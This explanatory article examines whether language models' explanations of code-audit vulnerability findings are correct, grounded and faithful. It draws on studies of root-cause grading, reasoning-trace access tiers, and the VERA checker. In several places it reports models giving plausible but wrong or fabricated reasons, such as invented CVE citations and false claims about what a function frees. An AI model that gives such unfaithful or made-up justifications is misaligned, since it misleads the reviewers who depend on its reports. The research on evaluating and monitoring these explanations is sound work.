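# Do language models' step-by-step explanations make security findings in code audits transparent?

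## What a security finding written by a language model contains

A code audit examines a program's source code for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Auditors have long done this by hand and with static analysers, programs that look for defects in code without running it. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work too. A model reports a possible vulnerability, usually with a few paragraphs of explanation. These paragraphs seem to show how the model reached its finding, which an older tool's bare warning does not.

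Each reported vulnerability is a finding. Its main part is the verdict, the model's decision that a piece of code is vulnerable or safe. A finding also has a location, an explanation, and sometimes a proof of concept (PoC), an input or small program that is supposed to trigger the flaw. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a product whose findings have a description, a list of code locations, ratings for severity and for the agent's confidence, and a section headed "Risk reasoning" on how an attacker could exploit the problem. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, keeps a public dashboard of vulnerabilities its models have found in software. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the record behind each entry holds a title, a bug class, a location, a description, technical details, reproduction steps, severity assessments and a digital fingerprint of the PoC. The record has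 no field for the text the model generated while working on the problem.

The person who receives a finding must decide whether it is real, how serious it is and what to fix. Anthropic, which develops such models, leaves the first decision to people, who triage a list of candidate vulnerabilities that its models find. Seriousness depends on more than the type of flaw. In its Claude Security product, Anthropic rates a finding by how exploitable it is in the customer's own code, and the dashboard keeps separate ratings from Claude, an outside security firm and the software's maintainer. The repair depends on the root cause, which is the condition and operation that make the vulnerability possible. If an explanation names the wrong operation, a developer may repair the wrong line even when the model is right that the code is vulnerable.

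### Some security terms

A false positive is a report of a vulnerability that the code does not contain. For example, a check elsewhere may already block the bad input, or the dangerous value may never occur. Researchers have to decide how to count less clear cases. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do not count a false positive when a model calls repaired code vulnerable but its explanation contains a correct analysis of the repair or some other sensible concern.

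The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard numbered catalogue of types of software weakness. CWE-125 is the out-of-bounds read. GCVE's *CWE-125 Out-of-bounds Read*, a page in a public vulnerability database, defines it as reading past the end, or before the beginning, of the intended buffer (a block of memory reserved for some data). If `name` is an array of eight characters, reading `name[12]` is an out-of-bounds read. It may crash the program or expose secrets in neighbouring memory to an attacker. CWE-787 is the out-of-bounds write, which CIRCL's *CWE-787 Out-of-bounds Write* defines the same way, except that the program writes outside the buffer instead of reading.

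A use-after-free (CWE-416) occurs when a program gives memory back to the system and then uses it anyway. Lu and colleagues reproduce an example from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of small programs with known flaws, which comes down to these two operations:

```
delete[] data;
printLongLine(data[0]);
```

Many findings also describe a path from untrusted input to a dangerous operation. In the following lines a web server takes text from a stranger and passes it to the operating system as part of a command:

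```
host = request.args["host"]
os.system("ping " + host)
```

The reviewer has to confirm every step in such a path, checking that an outsider controls the value, that the value reaches the operation, and that no check along the way stops it. This is easy when the path is two lines long, but in a large program the steps may be spread across a dozen files, and the reviewer then uses the explanation to find them.

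### What the reader sees of the model's reasoning

Many current models generate a long step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The reader of a finding rarely gets the original trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an observer may have into four access tiers, ordered by how close they are to the model's computation.

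| Tier | What the observer has | What can go wrong on the way to it |
|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | The model's activations (the numbers inside the network) and the causal pathways among them | This is the starting point |
| II. Raw reasoning trace | The text generated before the answer | The trace may be incomplete, or a story made up afterwards |
| III. Processed trace | A summary, or a filtered or compressed version | Hedging, backtracking and self-correction may vanish; unsupported claims and a false air of coherence may creep in |
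| IV. User-facing explanation | The account in the interface or report | Clarity, company policy or persuasion may come before fidelity |

The loss of hedging has practical consequences for an auditor. Suppose a trace contains the remark that a copy may overflow, although the caller probably checks the length first. A summary that mentions the overflow but not the caller omits what the reviewer should look up. Li and colleagues leave the question of how often summaries do this to future work, and their experiments cover only Tiers I and II.

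The tier depends largely on the provider. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation, no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but recent models return no reasoning text by default. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas. Several of those recent models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI's programming interface also doesn't return reasoning tokens (the units of text in the trace). *When the Chain Breaks*, a 2026 study of errors in reasoning traces, lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as providers that showed raw traces as of March. An auditor's choice of model therefore determines which tests of the reasoning anyone outside the company can run.

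The PoC is something to run against the program, not an account of the model's reasoning, so it does not belong on this ladder. A working PoC can show that a flaw exists without showing how the model found it.

### Four questions in one word

To call a finding "transparent" may mean that it gives a good answer to any of these questions:

1. Is the reason correct? It is if the explanation names the real root cause. Answering takes independent knowledge of the flaw, for which the developers' own fix often serves.
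2. Is the explanation grounded? It is if the code supplied supports each of its claims, and a reader can check this with the code alone.
3. Is it faithful? It is if it reflects what actually determined the verdict. This concerns the model, so reading the code more closely does not help.
4. Can a reader use it to catch errors? That depends on the reader as much as on the text, and only a trial with readers can settle it.

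An explanation can do well on one question and poorly on another. It can describe a parsing loop accurately, line by line, and still miss a flaw after the loop. It can also name the right root cause but include an invented detail about the caller.

Li and colleagues describe a case relevant to the second and fourth questions. A model wrote that null characters inside a string would make `strlen` return too short a length, so that `strcpy` and `strcat` would overflow the buffer. All three functions stop at the same null character, so the overflow cannot happen this way. A jury of language models that had been given the reference answer unanimously accepted the analysis, but human reviewers rejected it.

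Their own list of properties only partly overlaps with these questions. It includes faithfulness and what they call behavioural monitorability, which is whether a given monitor can detect a given property better than a simple baseline. It also includes visibility, meaning only that some reasoning is shown, and localizability, meaning that researchers can isolate a compact mechanism inside the network. Correctness and grounding are not separate entries because the list follows the chain from the model to its monitor, while an audit also involves the code.

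### Plausible and faithful explanations

Faithfulness is the hardest of these notions to keep in mind, because a good explanation feels faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Researchers now generally cite this version of the distinction, though the paper did not invent it and traces the phrase "faithful interpretability" back to 1985. Its example is a system with an extra component that is trained on human-written explanations to explain the system's decisions. The component learns to sound like a person with good reasons, but nothing in the training ties its text to the decision.

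They argue for separating plausibility from faithfulness because of what can happen when people confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst case. A code reviewer is better off than this judge in one respect, because the reviewer can check the code, and a real flaw is real however the model found it. Faithfulness starts to matter when people stop checking, for example when a team accepts the model's "safe" verdicts on files that nobody will read because it has seen twenty well-argued findings.

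People explain things to one another to learn, to check whether the other person has understood, to teach, to assign blame, and to justify and persuade. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) draws on research into these purposes and concludes that plausibility is an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. An explanation may be convincing whether or not the model was right. On this view, building systems to give plausible explanations is an ethical matter, and plausibility does not replace faithfulness.

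Jacovi and Goldberg reject three ways of testing whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its decision. People cannot measure faithfulness by judging an explanation's quality, because if they already knew how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the answer key does not work, since a faithful explanation of a mistaken decision should look mistaken. Better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights had no connection with how the system decided.

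The remaining evidence is indirect and rests on assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Another is that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned about them similarly. A third is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently of the rest. This third assumption underlies the erasure test, which removes what the explanation marks as important and checks whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it, and they note that such tests are much better at refuting faithfulness than at proving it. They expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, and call for measuring degrees of faithfulness by task and type of input instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still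 describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### The get_conn_text function

Lu and colleagues report a case in which the four questions have different answers. The C function `get_conn_text` converts a connection's address into readable text and contains an out-of-bounds read. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, correctly labeled the function "vulnerable". But its explanation attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf` and favorably described the call to `strncpy`, which is the actual flaw.

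The wrong explanation sounds plausible because programmers learn early to distrust `sprintf`, which writes formatted text into a buffer without any limit on length. `strncpy`, which copies text up to a stated maximum, has a reputation as the careful alternative. But even when that maximum fits the destination, `strncpy` can read past the end of the source. C marks the end of a text with a null terminator, and if the source is shorter than the maximum and has no terminator, `strncpy` keeps reading into whatever memory comes next. Addresses of Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, can lack a terminator. Developers of the web server nginx fixed a similar over-read in their own code, and nginx's *Fixed handling of non-null-terminated unix sockets* lists FreeBSD, macOS, NetBSD and OpenBSD as systems that can return such addresses.

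So the reason is wrong. Lu and colleagues count a case like this as a missed vulnerability, even though the verdict is correct. Among ten other models, about three in ten correct verdicts came with a wrong reason.

Each claim in the finding has to be checked against the code separately. The function does call `sprintf`, but the call alone does not show an overflow, which can happen only if the longest possible text does not fit the destination. The code does not support the claim that the `strncpy` call is safe.

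Nobody can tell from this output whether the explanation is faithful. The `sprintf` call may have tipped the model towards "vulnerable", in which case the explanation faithfully reports a bad reason. Or something else may have done so, such as a general resemblance to vulnerable code or even the `strncpy` call itself, and the model then produced the most conventional justification. The text would be the same in both cases. Lu and colleagues suspect that models often reach right verdicts through superficial patterns, and they may be right about this one, but comparing an explanation with the known root cause tests only whether the explanation is correct, not how the model reached its verdict. Their material also comes from late in the process. They speak of reasoning traces, but the text they grade is a field called `root_cause` in the model's output, which is closer to Tier IV than to Tier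 II.

The explanation names two specific calls, which gives a reviewer more to check than a bare "vulnerable" would. A reviewer who knows how `strncpy` treats a source without a terminator could find the real flaw by checking the call that the explanation praises. One who doesn't might replace `sprintf` with a bounded version, mark the finding as fixed and leave the over-read in place.

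## Comparing the stated reason with the real root cause

For vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed, most of what a grader needs to judge a model's explanation is public, including the code before and after the fix, the commit message, and often a discussion of the cause. Researchers use these records to write a reference answer, show a model the old code, and compare its explanation with the reference. The CWE type alone is too broad for this comparison. If a function reads from five arrays, an explanation that blames the wrong one would still match "out-of-bounds read".

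### Building the answer key

Lu and colleagues began with three collections of fixed vulnerabilities, PrimeVul, ReposVul and R2Vul. Their creators had tried to separate security fixes from the unrelated cleanup that programmers often include in the same change. Further filtering left 5,078 CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), covering 149 types of weakness in the CWE classification.

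GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then wrote a report on each one using the catalogue entry, the code change, the developers' discussions on GitHub and any screenshots. A screenshot of the calculator program opening on the target machine, for example, can be good evidence that an attacker can run commands there. Each report names the root cause and describes how the fix removes it. GPT-5 also rated its confidence in each report from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers took over every report with a rating below 4 or conflicting evidence, which left 4,998 usable reports.

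The main experiment used 114 CVEs, each with a vulnerable and a patched version of the code, for a total of 228 samples. The models saw each function with its context, including its callers, the functions it calls, type definitions and global variables. The ten models ranged from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model answered two prompts. The basic prompt asks whether the code contains a vulnerability, and why. The CWE-guided prompt names a vulnerability type, such as use-after-free, and asks whether the code contains it.

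GPT-5, the LLM judge, then compared each stated reason with the report and answered "match" or "mismatch". Two of the researchers checked its work by hand. In an earlier version of the paper, they reviewed 200 explanations that GPT-5 had rejected, 20 from each model, and found it wrong on six. The later version raises the number of hand-coded traces to 400. A check of rejected explanations cannot show how often a judge accepts a bad one, as the jury of language models did with the false `strlen` argument.

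### Scoring the verdict and the reason together

| The code is | The model's verdict | Its reason | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Match | True positive |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Mismatch | False negative (a miss) |
| Vulnerable | Safe | Any | False negative |
| Patched | Safe | Any | True negative |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Mismatch | False positive |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Match | True negative |

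The scoring rules are strict for vulnerable code and lenient for patched code. If a vulnerable function has two flaws and the model describes the one that isn't in the catalogue, it gets no credit, even though the finding would be useful to a developer. Some of the reasons marked wrong may therefore describe real bugs.

The detection score, which is based only on verdicts, and the reasoning score, which follows the table, are both F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are true) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions the model catches). It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

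A hypothetical model examines 100 vulnerable functions and their 100 patched versions, and raises 80 alarms on the vulnerable code and 60 on the patched code. For detection, that gives 80 true positives (TP), 60 false positives (FP) and 20 false negatives (FN), so F1 is 160/240, or 66.7%. The model identifies the real root cause in 50 of the 80 true alarms, and correctly analyzes the repair in 10 of the 60 false alarms. When its reasoning is scored, the 30 true alarms with wrong reasons count as misses, and the 10 false alarms with a correct analysis no longer count as false positives. TP, FP and FN are then 50 each, so the reasoning F1 is 100/200, or 50%.

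Real models' scores fell by about as much when the stated reason also had to match the real root cause. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each scored above 60% for detection alone, but below 50% when their reasons were counted. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored below 10% on the stricter measure.

### What the 30.3% includes

Across both prompts, the ten models gave 2,394 correct verdicts, of which 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong reason. With the basic prompt, 34.6% of 1,172 correct verdicts had a wrong reason, compared with 26.1% of 1,222 when the prompt named the CWE. The earlier version of the paper reported 36.4% overall.

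The denominator of the 30.3% must include correct "safe" verdicts on patched code as well as true alarms. Ten models judging 114 vulnerable functions give only 1,140 verdicts on vulnerable code per prompt, fewer than the 1,172 or 1,222 correct verdicts. Among true alarms alone, the share of wrong reasons could be higher or lower than 30.3%, depending on how the 725 wrong reasons divide between vulnerable and patched code.

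If every model answered every time, 52.5% of the 4,560 verdicts were correct. Guessing would get about 50% right, because half of the samples are vulnerable. Many of the correct verdicts may therefore have been lucky guesses, which seldom come with a good reason.

The two prompts resemble different tasks. An auditor who opens an unfamiliar file doesn't know what type of flaw to look for, so 34.6% is the more relevant figure. The CWE-guided prompt is closer to checking a static analyser's warning, which already specifies the type of flaw. It also makes the grading easier to pass because it rules out most of the wrong types before the model starts.

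### The same function before and after the fix

Lu and colleagues also scored each vulnerable and patched pair as a unit, because a model that calls everything vulnerable will flag every flawed version. A model passes a pair only if it names the root cause in the vulnerable version and recognises, for a valid reason, that the patched version is safe. Even Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 passed fewer than 30% of the pairs. Random guessing would get both verdicts right on 25% of the pairs, but without the reasons required to pass. Naming the CWE raised the pass rates.

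Testing a model on vulnerable and repaired versions of the same code is harder than most audits, because the two versions may differ by a single condition. But the comparison isolates the root cause that an explanation should identify. If a model explains an overflow the same way before and after a developer adds the length check that prevents it, the explanation doesn't depend on the missing check, even if its wording suggests otherwise. Developers face the same situation when they ask a model whether a repair worked.

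### Rewriting the code without changing what it does

Another test keeps the flaw and changes the code around it. Lu and colleagues took 100 samples from the Juliet Test Suite, chosen because its programs are small and compile easily. They used 20 samples for each of five CWE types and marked the lines responsible for each flaw. Then they removed comments that revealed the answer and applied 26 kinds of rewriting to the unmarked code. Each new version had to compile, and at least two of three language models had to judge that it behaved the same as the original.

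A model that understood the flaw should give the same reason for both versions. With the basic prompt, however, rewriting cut the average reasoning F1 by about half, a drop of 26.7 percentage points from 53.5%. When the prompt named the CWE, the average fell by 14.5 points, from 62.0% to 47.5%.

| Model | Basic prompt, original | Basic prompt, rewritten | CWE named, original | CWE named, rewritten |
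|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 22.9% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
| Grok 4 | 69.2% | 23.6% | 92.8% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 71.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 89.1% | 72.1% | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.0% | 24.1% | 51.5% | 57.8% |

The figures in the table are reasoning F1 scores. Each is based on only about fifty vulnerable programs, so small differences between models mean little, and Claude 4 Sonnet's improvement in the last column may be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 46-point fall with the basic prompt is too large to be due to chance.

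The cause of the declines is less certain. Lu and colleagues' interpretation is that irrelevant features of the code distracted the models, but the models may instead have remembered the original programs. Juliet has been public for years, and a model that has seen a test program along with its documented flaw can give the right reason without analysing the code. Rewriting the program makes it harder to recognise. Under both explanations, the stated reason depended on more than the flaw, but a model that relied on memory would do worse on private code even before it was rewritten.

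### Twelve ways to be wrong

Two of the researchers read failed explanations and sorted the errors into 12 types. One type is looking at the wrong part of the code. Four involve misunderstanding what the code does, four involve faulty logic, and three involve the way a model generates text, such as making things up or repeating general advice.

A data-flow misunderstanding is an error in tracing a value through the program. For example, the model may report that untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation when an earlier line has already sanitized it. The researchers use the term "fallacy of incomplete evidence" for an explanation that includes all the evidence for a claim but omits the check that refutes it. Spurious causality means mistaking a surface feature for the cause, and the explanation that gave `sprintf` as the cause in `get_conn_text` looks like an example.

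Errors tend to occur together. For example, a model that misreads which branch of the program runs will often argue from incomplete evidence, because it never considered the branch with the check. GPT-5 labeled the rest of the failures with up to four of the 12 types each. Most labels fell under misunderstood code and faulty logic, and fewer under outright invention. A reviewer who looks for variables and functions that don't exist will therefore miss most bad explanations, because most discuss real lines but misstate what those lines do.

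### A study with nearly perfect grades

Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) gave explanations much better marks in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*. They tested four low-cost models on vulnerable C, C++ and Python functions from ReposVul, one of the collections that Lu and colleagues used. One person graded 986 explanations from 0 to 2 for correctness and for comprehensiveness. Full marks for correctness required the right vulnerability type, location and root cause. Full marks for comprehensiveness also required an explanation of how to exploit or repair the flaw.

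Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, averaged 1.956 for correctness and 1.928 for comprehensiveness, or 1.942 overall. Of its 251 explanations, 235 received full marks on both. Even the lowest-scoring model, GPT-4.1 Mini, averaged 1.839.

The samples explain part of the difference. Every function in this study was vulnerable, so no model could raise a false alarm, and one that flagged everything would have had a perfect detection score. Given only the code, Gemini 3 Flash caught 98.5% of the functions. *AutoTrace* (Zibaeirad, Vieira and Zimmermann, 2026) tested the same model on pairs of vulnerable and patched samples, where it caught 87.5% of the vulnerable ones but also flagged 69.5% of the patched ones. The code and prompts differed between the studies, but these results suggest that a high detection rate on vulnerable code alone is weak evidence that a model can recognise safe code.

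Missing patched code cannot be the whole explanation, because the grades concern reasons given for functions that really were vulnerable. In a side experiment by Lu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model from the same generation as Haiku 4.5, scored 70.2% for reasoning recall with a simple prompt, which works out to a correct verdict and reason for 40 of 57 vulnerable functions. Haiku 4.5 received full marks for correctness on 243 of 251. The smaller model is unlikely to reason so much better, so the grading and the choice of functions probably account for much of the gap.

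The interprocedural study's only grader compared the explanations with the catalogue's data on the type of flaw, the affected lines and the patch. Lu and colleagues' judge had a full report on the root cause, which contains more details that an explanation could contradict. The grades are also puzzling, because GPT-4.1 Mini called 24.4% of the vulnerable functions safe when it had only the function's code, yet only 6.8% of its explanations got zero for correctness. An explanation of why a vulnerable function is safe should get zero, so either the graded sample contained few of the model's misses or the grading was generous.

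The graded explanations also came from the setting in which models saw a single function, without the functions that call it or that it calls. Lira and colleagues describe a flaw in libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, that cannot be judged from one function alone. One function reports success but returns a null pointer, and another uses the pointer without checking it. Whether the first function is at fault depends on the second. But adding such context did not help the models detect flaws. On the functions that allowed the comparison, GPT-4.1 Mini's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 54.0% when the researchers added the functions that the target calls, and Haiku 4.5's rate hardly changed.

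These grades are decent evidence that cheap models can describe a known type of flaw well when the code contains one, but a reviewer with a new finding does not yet know whether the flaw is real.

### Models trained to detect vulnerabilities

Security teams sometimes fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether this teaches a model the real causes of vulnerabilities. They trained five open models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on vulnerable functions, together with either the patched versions or unrelated harmless functions. With each kind of training data, they taught the models to give either a verdict alone or a verdict with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.4 had written the reasoning for these training examples after being given the correct answer and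 the developer's commit message.

Llama 3.1 8B, trained on verdicts with unrelated harmless code, seemed to do well on similar code, catching 85.0% of vulnerable functions and flagging 23.7% of harmless ones. When the harmless functions were patched versions of vulnerable ones instead, it flagged 94.4% of them. Huang and colleagues call this a "semantic trap", in which the model has learned what vulnerable code tends to look like and so flags patched functions, which look almost the same.

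Llama's detection rate rose to 97.0% on the test with patched code, although the vulnerable functions came from the same pool. This rise suggests that memorization may have contributed. If the researchers split the two datasets separately, most of these functions were already in Llama's training data, labelled as vulnerable, and the patched versions would have been close copies of code it had memorized.

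Training with written reasoning lowered the false alarm rate on patched code to 64.6%, but the detection rate also fell, to 69.4%. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well the model separates vulnerable from patched code, grew only from 2.6 to 4.8 percentage points. Most of the drop in false alarms came from the model flagging less code of either kind. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the loss in detection and suggest that a model answers "safe" by default when it cannot complete an argument for a flaw.

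Reasoning did make the verdicts steadier. The researchers applied seven harmless edits, such as new function names, extra comments and code that can never run. Models trained on verdicts alone lost 3.9 to 7.2 points of detection F1, while the models with reasoning mostly lost about one point or less. The edits come from earlier work by Ullah and colleagues. Their SecLLMHolmes framework (2024) was an early attempt to test whether models could both identify vulnerabilities and reason about them. Ullah and colleagues found that models gave inconsistent answers to the same question and that small changes to the code could alter the result.

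When the reasoning models failed, their errors resembled those in Lu and colleagues' list. False alarms often came from misreading the order in which code runs or from wrong beliefs about library functions. Misses more often involved confusion about what a CWE type covers or about programs that do several things at once. A language model labeled the errors by comparing the failed reasoning with GPT-5.4's, and Huang and colleagues warn that the labels describe the written reasoning rather than what happened inside the reasoning model.

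### How far the results carry over to newer models

GPT-5 helped write the reports that served as the answer key in Lu and colleagues' study, and then graded the answers. If it described a flaw incorrectly in a report, it would probably reject a correct explanation and accept one with the same mistake. The two researchers reviewed the reports to which GPT-5 assigned low confidence, so a mistake made with high confidence could go uncorrected. GPT-5 was not among the ten models tested, so it did not grade its own answers. *VERA*, the grading method of *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), uses three judge models from different companies.

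These graders also compared text with text, without running the program to see whether the input described in an explanation would cause the failure. This may not matter much for a well-documented CVE, because the developers have usually established the cause. It matters more when a model proposes a flaw that is missing from the answer key, since running the code could show that the model had found something new.

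All ten models in the main experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and later systems have done better. In a separate test of 114 samples, Lu and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with DAGVUL, their method for structuring a model's reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 reached a reasoning F1 of 69.6% with a simple prompt and 76.1%, its best result, when the prompt named the CWE and included similar known examples. Lu and colleagues also report exploratory results for two coding agents, 78.5% for Anthropic's Claude Code and 81.4% for OpenAI's Codex, but do not state which dataset they used. The share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons is probably below 30.3% for current systems, but these scores come from different samples, so they can't be used to calculate how far below.

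Several models released in 2026 still often failed to tell vulnerable code from patched code. Zibaeirad and colleagues gave seven models 771 pairs of vulnerable and patched samples, which differed by a median of three lines. The models also received the CWE type, the variable to watch and the relevant path through the program, which is more help than an auditor normally has. Gemini 3 Flash had the best accuracy, 59.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. It cleared only 30.5% of the patched samples, so it judged both samples correctly in at most 30.5% of pairs. MiniMax-M2.7 was less accurate (57.5%) but more balanced, catching 60.3% of vulnerable samples and clearing 54.7% of patched ones.

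This test graded the models' verdicts but not their reasons, and its labels are less reliable than those in Lu and colleagues' study. An automated tool produced the labels by tracing each flaw to the operation that triggers it. Where expert annotations existed, the tool picked the same function in 64.8% of cases and the same line in 28.0%. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the labels.

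## Checking each claim in the explanation against the code

A new finding comes without a fix or a reference report, so a reviewer can't compare its explanation with a known root cause but can still check it against the code. *HalluJudge* (2026), a study of automated code review, gives an example where the code is enough. A programmer changed a Java method to look up a user asynchronously, and a language model generated a review comment warning of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a query. The changed lines contain no query. The user service may contain one, but nothing in the code under review supports the warning.

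With a longer explanation, the reviewer has to split the text into separate claims and check each one against the code. This means checking whether the variable exists, whether the operation does what the explanation claims, whether the program can reach it in the order described, and whether anything supports the assumptions about other functions. The reviewer then checks whether the verdict follows from the claims that pass. The supplied code won't be enough to settle some claims. For example, "the caller checks the length" may be true in a file that the reviewer has not opened. The reviewer therefore needs "unclear" as a possible result, as in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), where a model labels each note from a static analyser as confirmed, refuted or unclear.

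*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report under review may bias an LLM judge used to check its claims against the code.

### A stale comment

In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University use a function that evicts an entry from a cache. Shortened, it does this:

```
e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
cache_remove(cache, key);      /* removes entry e */
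if (--e->refs == 0) {
    free(e->name);
    free(e);
    audit_log("evicted %s", e->name);
}
```

Here `e` points to the entry, and `e->refs` counts how many parts of the program still use it. When the count reaches zero, the program frees the name and the entry, then reads the name again for a log message, which is the use-after-free. `cache_remove` only removes the key from an index and frees nothing, as a comment in its definition explains. The comment beside the call is out of date.

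A language model correctly reported a use-after-free in this function but incorrectly wrote that `cache_remove` frees `e`. If that were true, the flaw would be the read of `e->refs` on the next line. An LLM judge accepted the explanation. A developer who followed it might move the counter above the call to `cache_remove`, and the log message would still read freed memory. The verdict and the CWE type are both right, so neither would alert the developer to the error, but reading the body of `cache_remove` would.

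### VERA's structured record

A program cannot easily check free-form prose against source code, so VERA, the system Hu and colleagues built, has the model put its analysis into a structured record. For memory flaws, the record tracks whether each piece of memory is null, allocated or freed. A double free means freeing memory that is already freed, and a memory leak occurs when the program loses its last pointer to memory that is still allocated.

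The record has four blocks:

1. **Scope** lists the relevant variables, their starting states, the operations on them, and any aliases (different names for the same memory).
2. **Trace** sets out the paths through the function and the change of state at each step.
3. **Property audit** states, for each CWE type, whether the trace shows a violation.
4. **Conclusion** gives the verdict and the condition that the code violates.

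In the cache example, the first block lists the lookup, the call to `cache_remove` and the read of `e->refs`, but omits both calls to `free` and the read in the log message. The trace shows `e` changing from allocated to freed at `cache_remove`. The property audit then identifies a use-after-free, and the conclusion is "vulnerable". Both are reasonable given the trace. The errors are in the first two blocks, which a program can compare with the source.

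VERA looks for eight types of error. It uses a parser, which breaks source code into its grammatical parts, to check for most of them, and a language model to check for those that depend on meaning.

| Error | Example | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Scope error | The record omits a call to `free` | Parser |
| External assumption | The record infers from a function's name that it frees memory | Language model |
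| State transition error | Memory becomes "freed" at an operation that frees nothing | Parser |
| Alias error | `p` and `q` share memory, but only `p` becomes "freed" | Language model |
| Incomplete trace | The trace skips an operation that the scope block lists | Parser |
| Fabricated path | The trace follows a branch that does not exist | Parser |
| Reliance on dead code | The evidence sits inside `if (0)`, which never runs | Parser |
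| Inconsistent verdict | The property audit finds a violation, but the conclusion is "safe" | Parser, with a language model for the written rationale |

For the cache function, the parser reports the missing operations and the false change of state, and the language model reports the assumption about `cache_remove`.

Some of the parser's checks are narrower than their names suggest. To detect a fabricated path, it only confirms that every path in the trace also appears in the record's own list of paths, so an invented branch passes if the model lists it there. The dead-code check recognises `if (0)` but not subtler conditions that can never hold. The completeness check requires only explicit calls to known functions such as `malloc` and `free`. In return, VERA can check an excerpt of a program without compiling it. It also gives a warning instead of an error when the operation that would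 settle a claim lies outside the excerpt.

### What two experts found in 64 pairs

Hu and colleagues first studied free-form explanations. Four models examined 64 pairs of functions, each made up of a function with a use-after-free flaw and its patched version, and two security experts read the answers. The models' verdicts were right only 46% to 60% of the time, and the models named the correct CWE type for 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. They called both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of the pairs.

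The experts also recorded how often a model cited outside knowledge, such as a CVE, and how often it relied on claims they could not confirm from the supplied code.

| Model | Responses citing outside knowledge | Share of those citations that were wrong | Responses with unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | Too few to count | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0% | None | 28% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0% | None | 22% |
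| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% | 61% | 34% |

These figures do not confirm the statement in Hu and colleagues' abstract that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The 61% is the share of Sonnet 5's outside citations that were wrong. The percentages in the last column are shares of all responses, including those with wrong verdicts. If each response had at most one citation, about 27% of Sonnet 5's responses contained a wrong one (61% of 44%). Adding the 34% with unverifiable claims gives 61%, but only if no response had both problems. For the other three models, the total cannot exceed 28%.

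A claim that can't be verified from a function's code alone may still be true. Sonnet 5 labeled the Linux kernel function `disk_seqf_stop` safe on the grounds that the kernel always passes it a valid argument. That may well be the convention, but a reviewer would have to check the callers to find out.

In at least one case, even the judgment that a model's claim is wrong is open to dispute. For another kernel function, `kvm_ioctl_create_device`, Sonnet 5 called both versions vulnerable and cited CVE-2019-6974. Hu and colleagues count this as a false reference, on the grounds that the CVE concerns reference counting rather than a use-after-free. But according to the CVE's public description, the reference-counting mistake is in this same function and leads to a use-after-free.

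### Planting errors to test the judges

Nobody has a complete list of the errors in real explanations, so it is hard to know how many a judge misses. Hu and colleagues therefore planted errors in records that Sonnet 5 had written, for example by deleting a change of state or reversing the verdict. Their 13 kinds of alteration produced 2,768 faulty records across five CWE types. They then compared VERA with three LLM judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, which were given the same records and instructions for the same eight checks.

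VERA's parser caught every planted error in path labels, state changes and verdicts, with false alarm rates of 5% or less. It was weaker on omissions, catching 53% to 68% of scope errors and 59% to 71% of incomplete traces, depending on the CWE type. GPT-4.1 caught only 10% to 44% of the incomplete traces. DeepSeek-V3 caught 63% to 79%, but also reported incomplete traces in 19% to 35% of records with a different planted error.

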